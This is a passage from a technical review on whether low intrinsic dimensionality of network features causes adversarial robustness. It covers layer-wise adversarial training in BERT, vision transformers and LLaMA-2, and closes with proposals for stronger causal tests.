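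### Which layer to perturb

A layer's dimension might also affect what adversarial training does there, even if it doesn't make a network robust by itself. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* to explain why adversarial training affects vision and language models differently. It makes image classifiers much more robust but lowers their clean accuracy. In encoder language models such as BERT, which turn a text into vectors for tasks like classification, robustness improves less, and clean accuracy stays about the same or improves.

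Their explanation rests on the manifold conjecture that real data lie near a low-dimensional surface in a much larger space. Training on adversarial examples that lie off the surface should improve robustness, and training on examples that stay close to it should improve accuracy on new data. If a layer's data occupy few of its dimensions, most perturbations move the data off the surface. For example, if the data fill a flat 20-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional layer, a random perturbation has on average 97% of its squared length outside the subspace, compared with 48% if the data fill 400 dimensions.

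In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, an earlier version of the same work, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbouring points. For each point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In $I$ dimensions, the logarithm of this ratio averages $1/I$, which is 0.5 in two dimensions and 0.05 in twenty. Unlike a PCA count, this method can recognise a curved surface as low-dimensional.

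They then divided the estimate by the layer's width. In vision models and in decoder language models such as LLaMA-2, which generate text, this ratio was lowest near the input and rose with depth. In the encoder models BERT and RoBERTa, it fell with depth. Ordinary adversarial training perturbs the input or first layer. By this account, that produces mostly off-surface examples in vision models and mostly on-surface examples in encoder models.

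This suggests perturbing whichever layer has the lowest relative dimension, which in BERT is the last. On Yelp reviews, standard BERT had an average accuracy of 8.0% under three attacks that replace words. Perturbing the last layer during training raised this to 75.9%, and clean accuracy stayed at 97.0%. A method that perturbs the first layer reached only 10.6%. Robustness rose steadily as the perturbed layer got closer to the last one. But in a vision transformer and in LLaMA-2, perturbing only the last layer worked about as well as standard training, as the theory predicts.

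These experiments vary which layer is perturbed but don't change the dimension of any layer. Depth changes along with dimension, so other differences between early and late layers could explain the trend within BERT. The opposite result in the vision transformer and LLaMA-2 shows that perturbing a late layer isn't enough in general, but those models also differ from BERT in their data, attacks and training. A stronger test would change the dimension of one layer and check whether adversarial training there becomes more effective as the dimension falls.

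The BERT result also shows that a network can become more robust without losing any feature dimensions. Altinisik and colleagues froze all the layers before the perturbed one and trained only what followed, so the features that reached the classifier, and therefore every measure of their dimension, must be the same before and after. However, the attacks choose which words to replace based on how the class probabilities change. A classifier whose probabilities barely move could defeat this search, in which case the figure would overstate its robustness.

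### How much of the link is causal

There is little evidence that low dimension causes robustness. The correlations involve different quantities, and each has a plausible explanation in which dimension plays no causal part. The interventions should be stronger evidence, but none changed dimension alone, and the largest reported gain came from an attack that failed.

Some results count against the idea that low-dimensional features make a network robust. The feature-matching method of Bashivan and colleagues greatly reduced the PCA count on CIFAR-10 without a clear gain in robustness over ordinary adversarial training. Nar and colleagues argue that low-rank features can make a network less robust by allowing smaller margins. The case for low-rank weights is no better, because weight decay lowers the rank of weights in ordinary training and standard networks are still easy to fool.

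Dimension most plausibly plays a limited causal role, in the early and middle layers. Sanyal and colleagues found an extra gain from penalising an earlier layer, which fits this idea, as do Leavitt and Morcos's measurements, but both studies used weak attacks.

A convincing test would use one architecture and one adversarial training recipe, and would raise and lower the feature dimension of a single layer by several amounts. It would hold the length of the features fixed, report the dimension reached, and compare networks with similar clean accuracy under AutoAttack and transferred attacks. If robustness rose when dimension was lowered and fell when it was raised, over several training runs, there would be much stronger evidence that low dimension is a cause of robustness.
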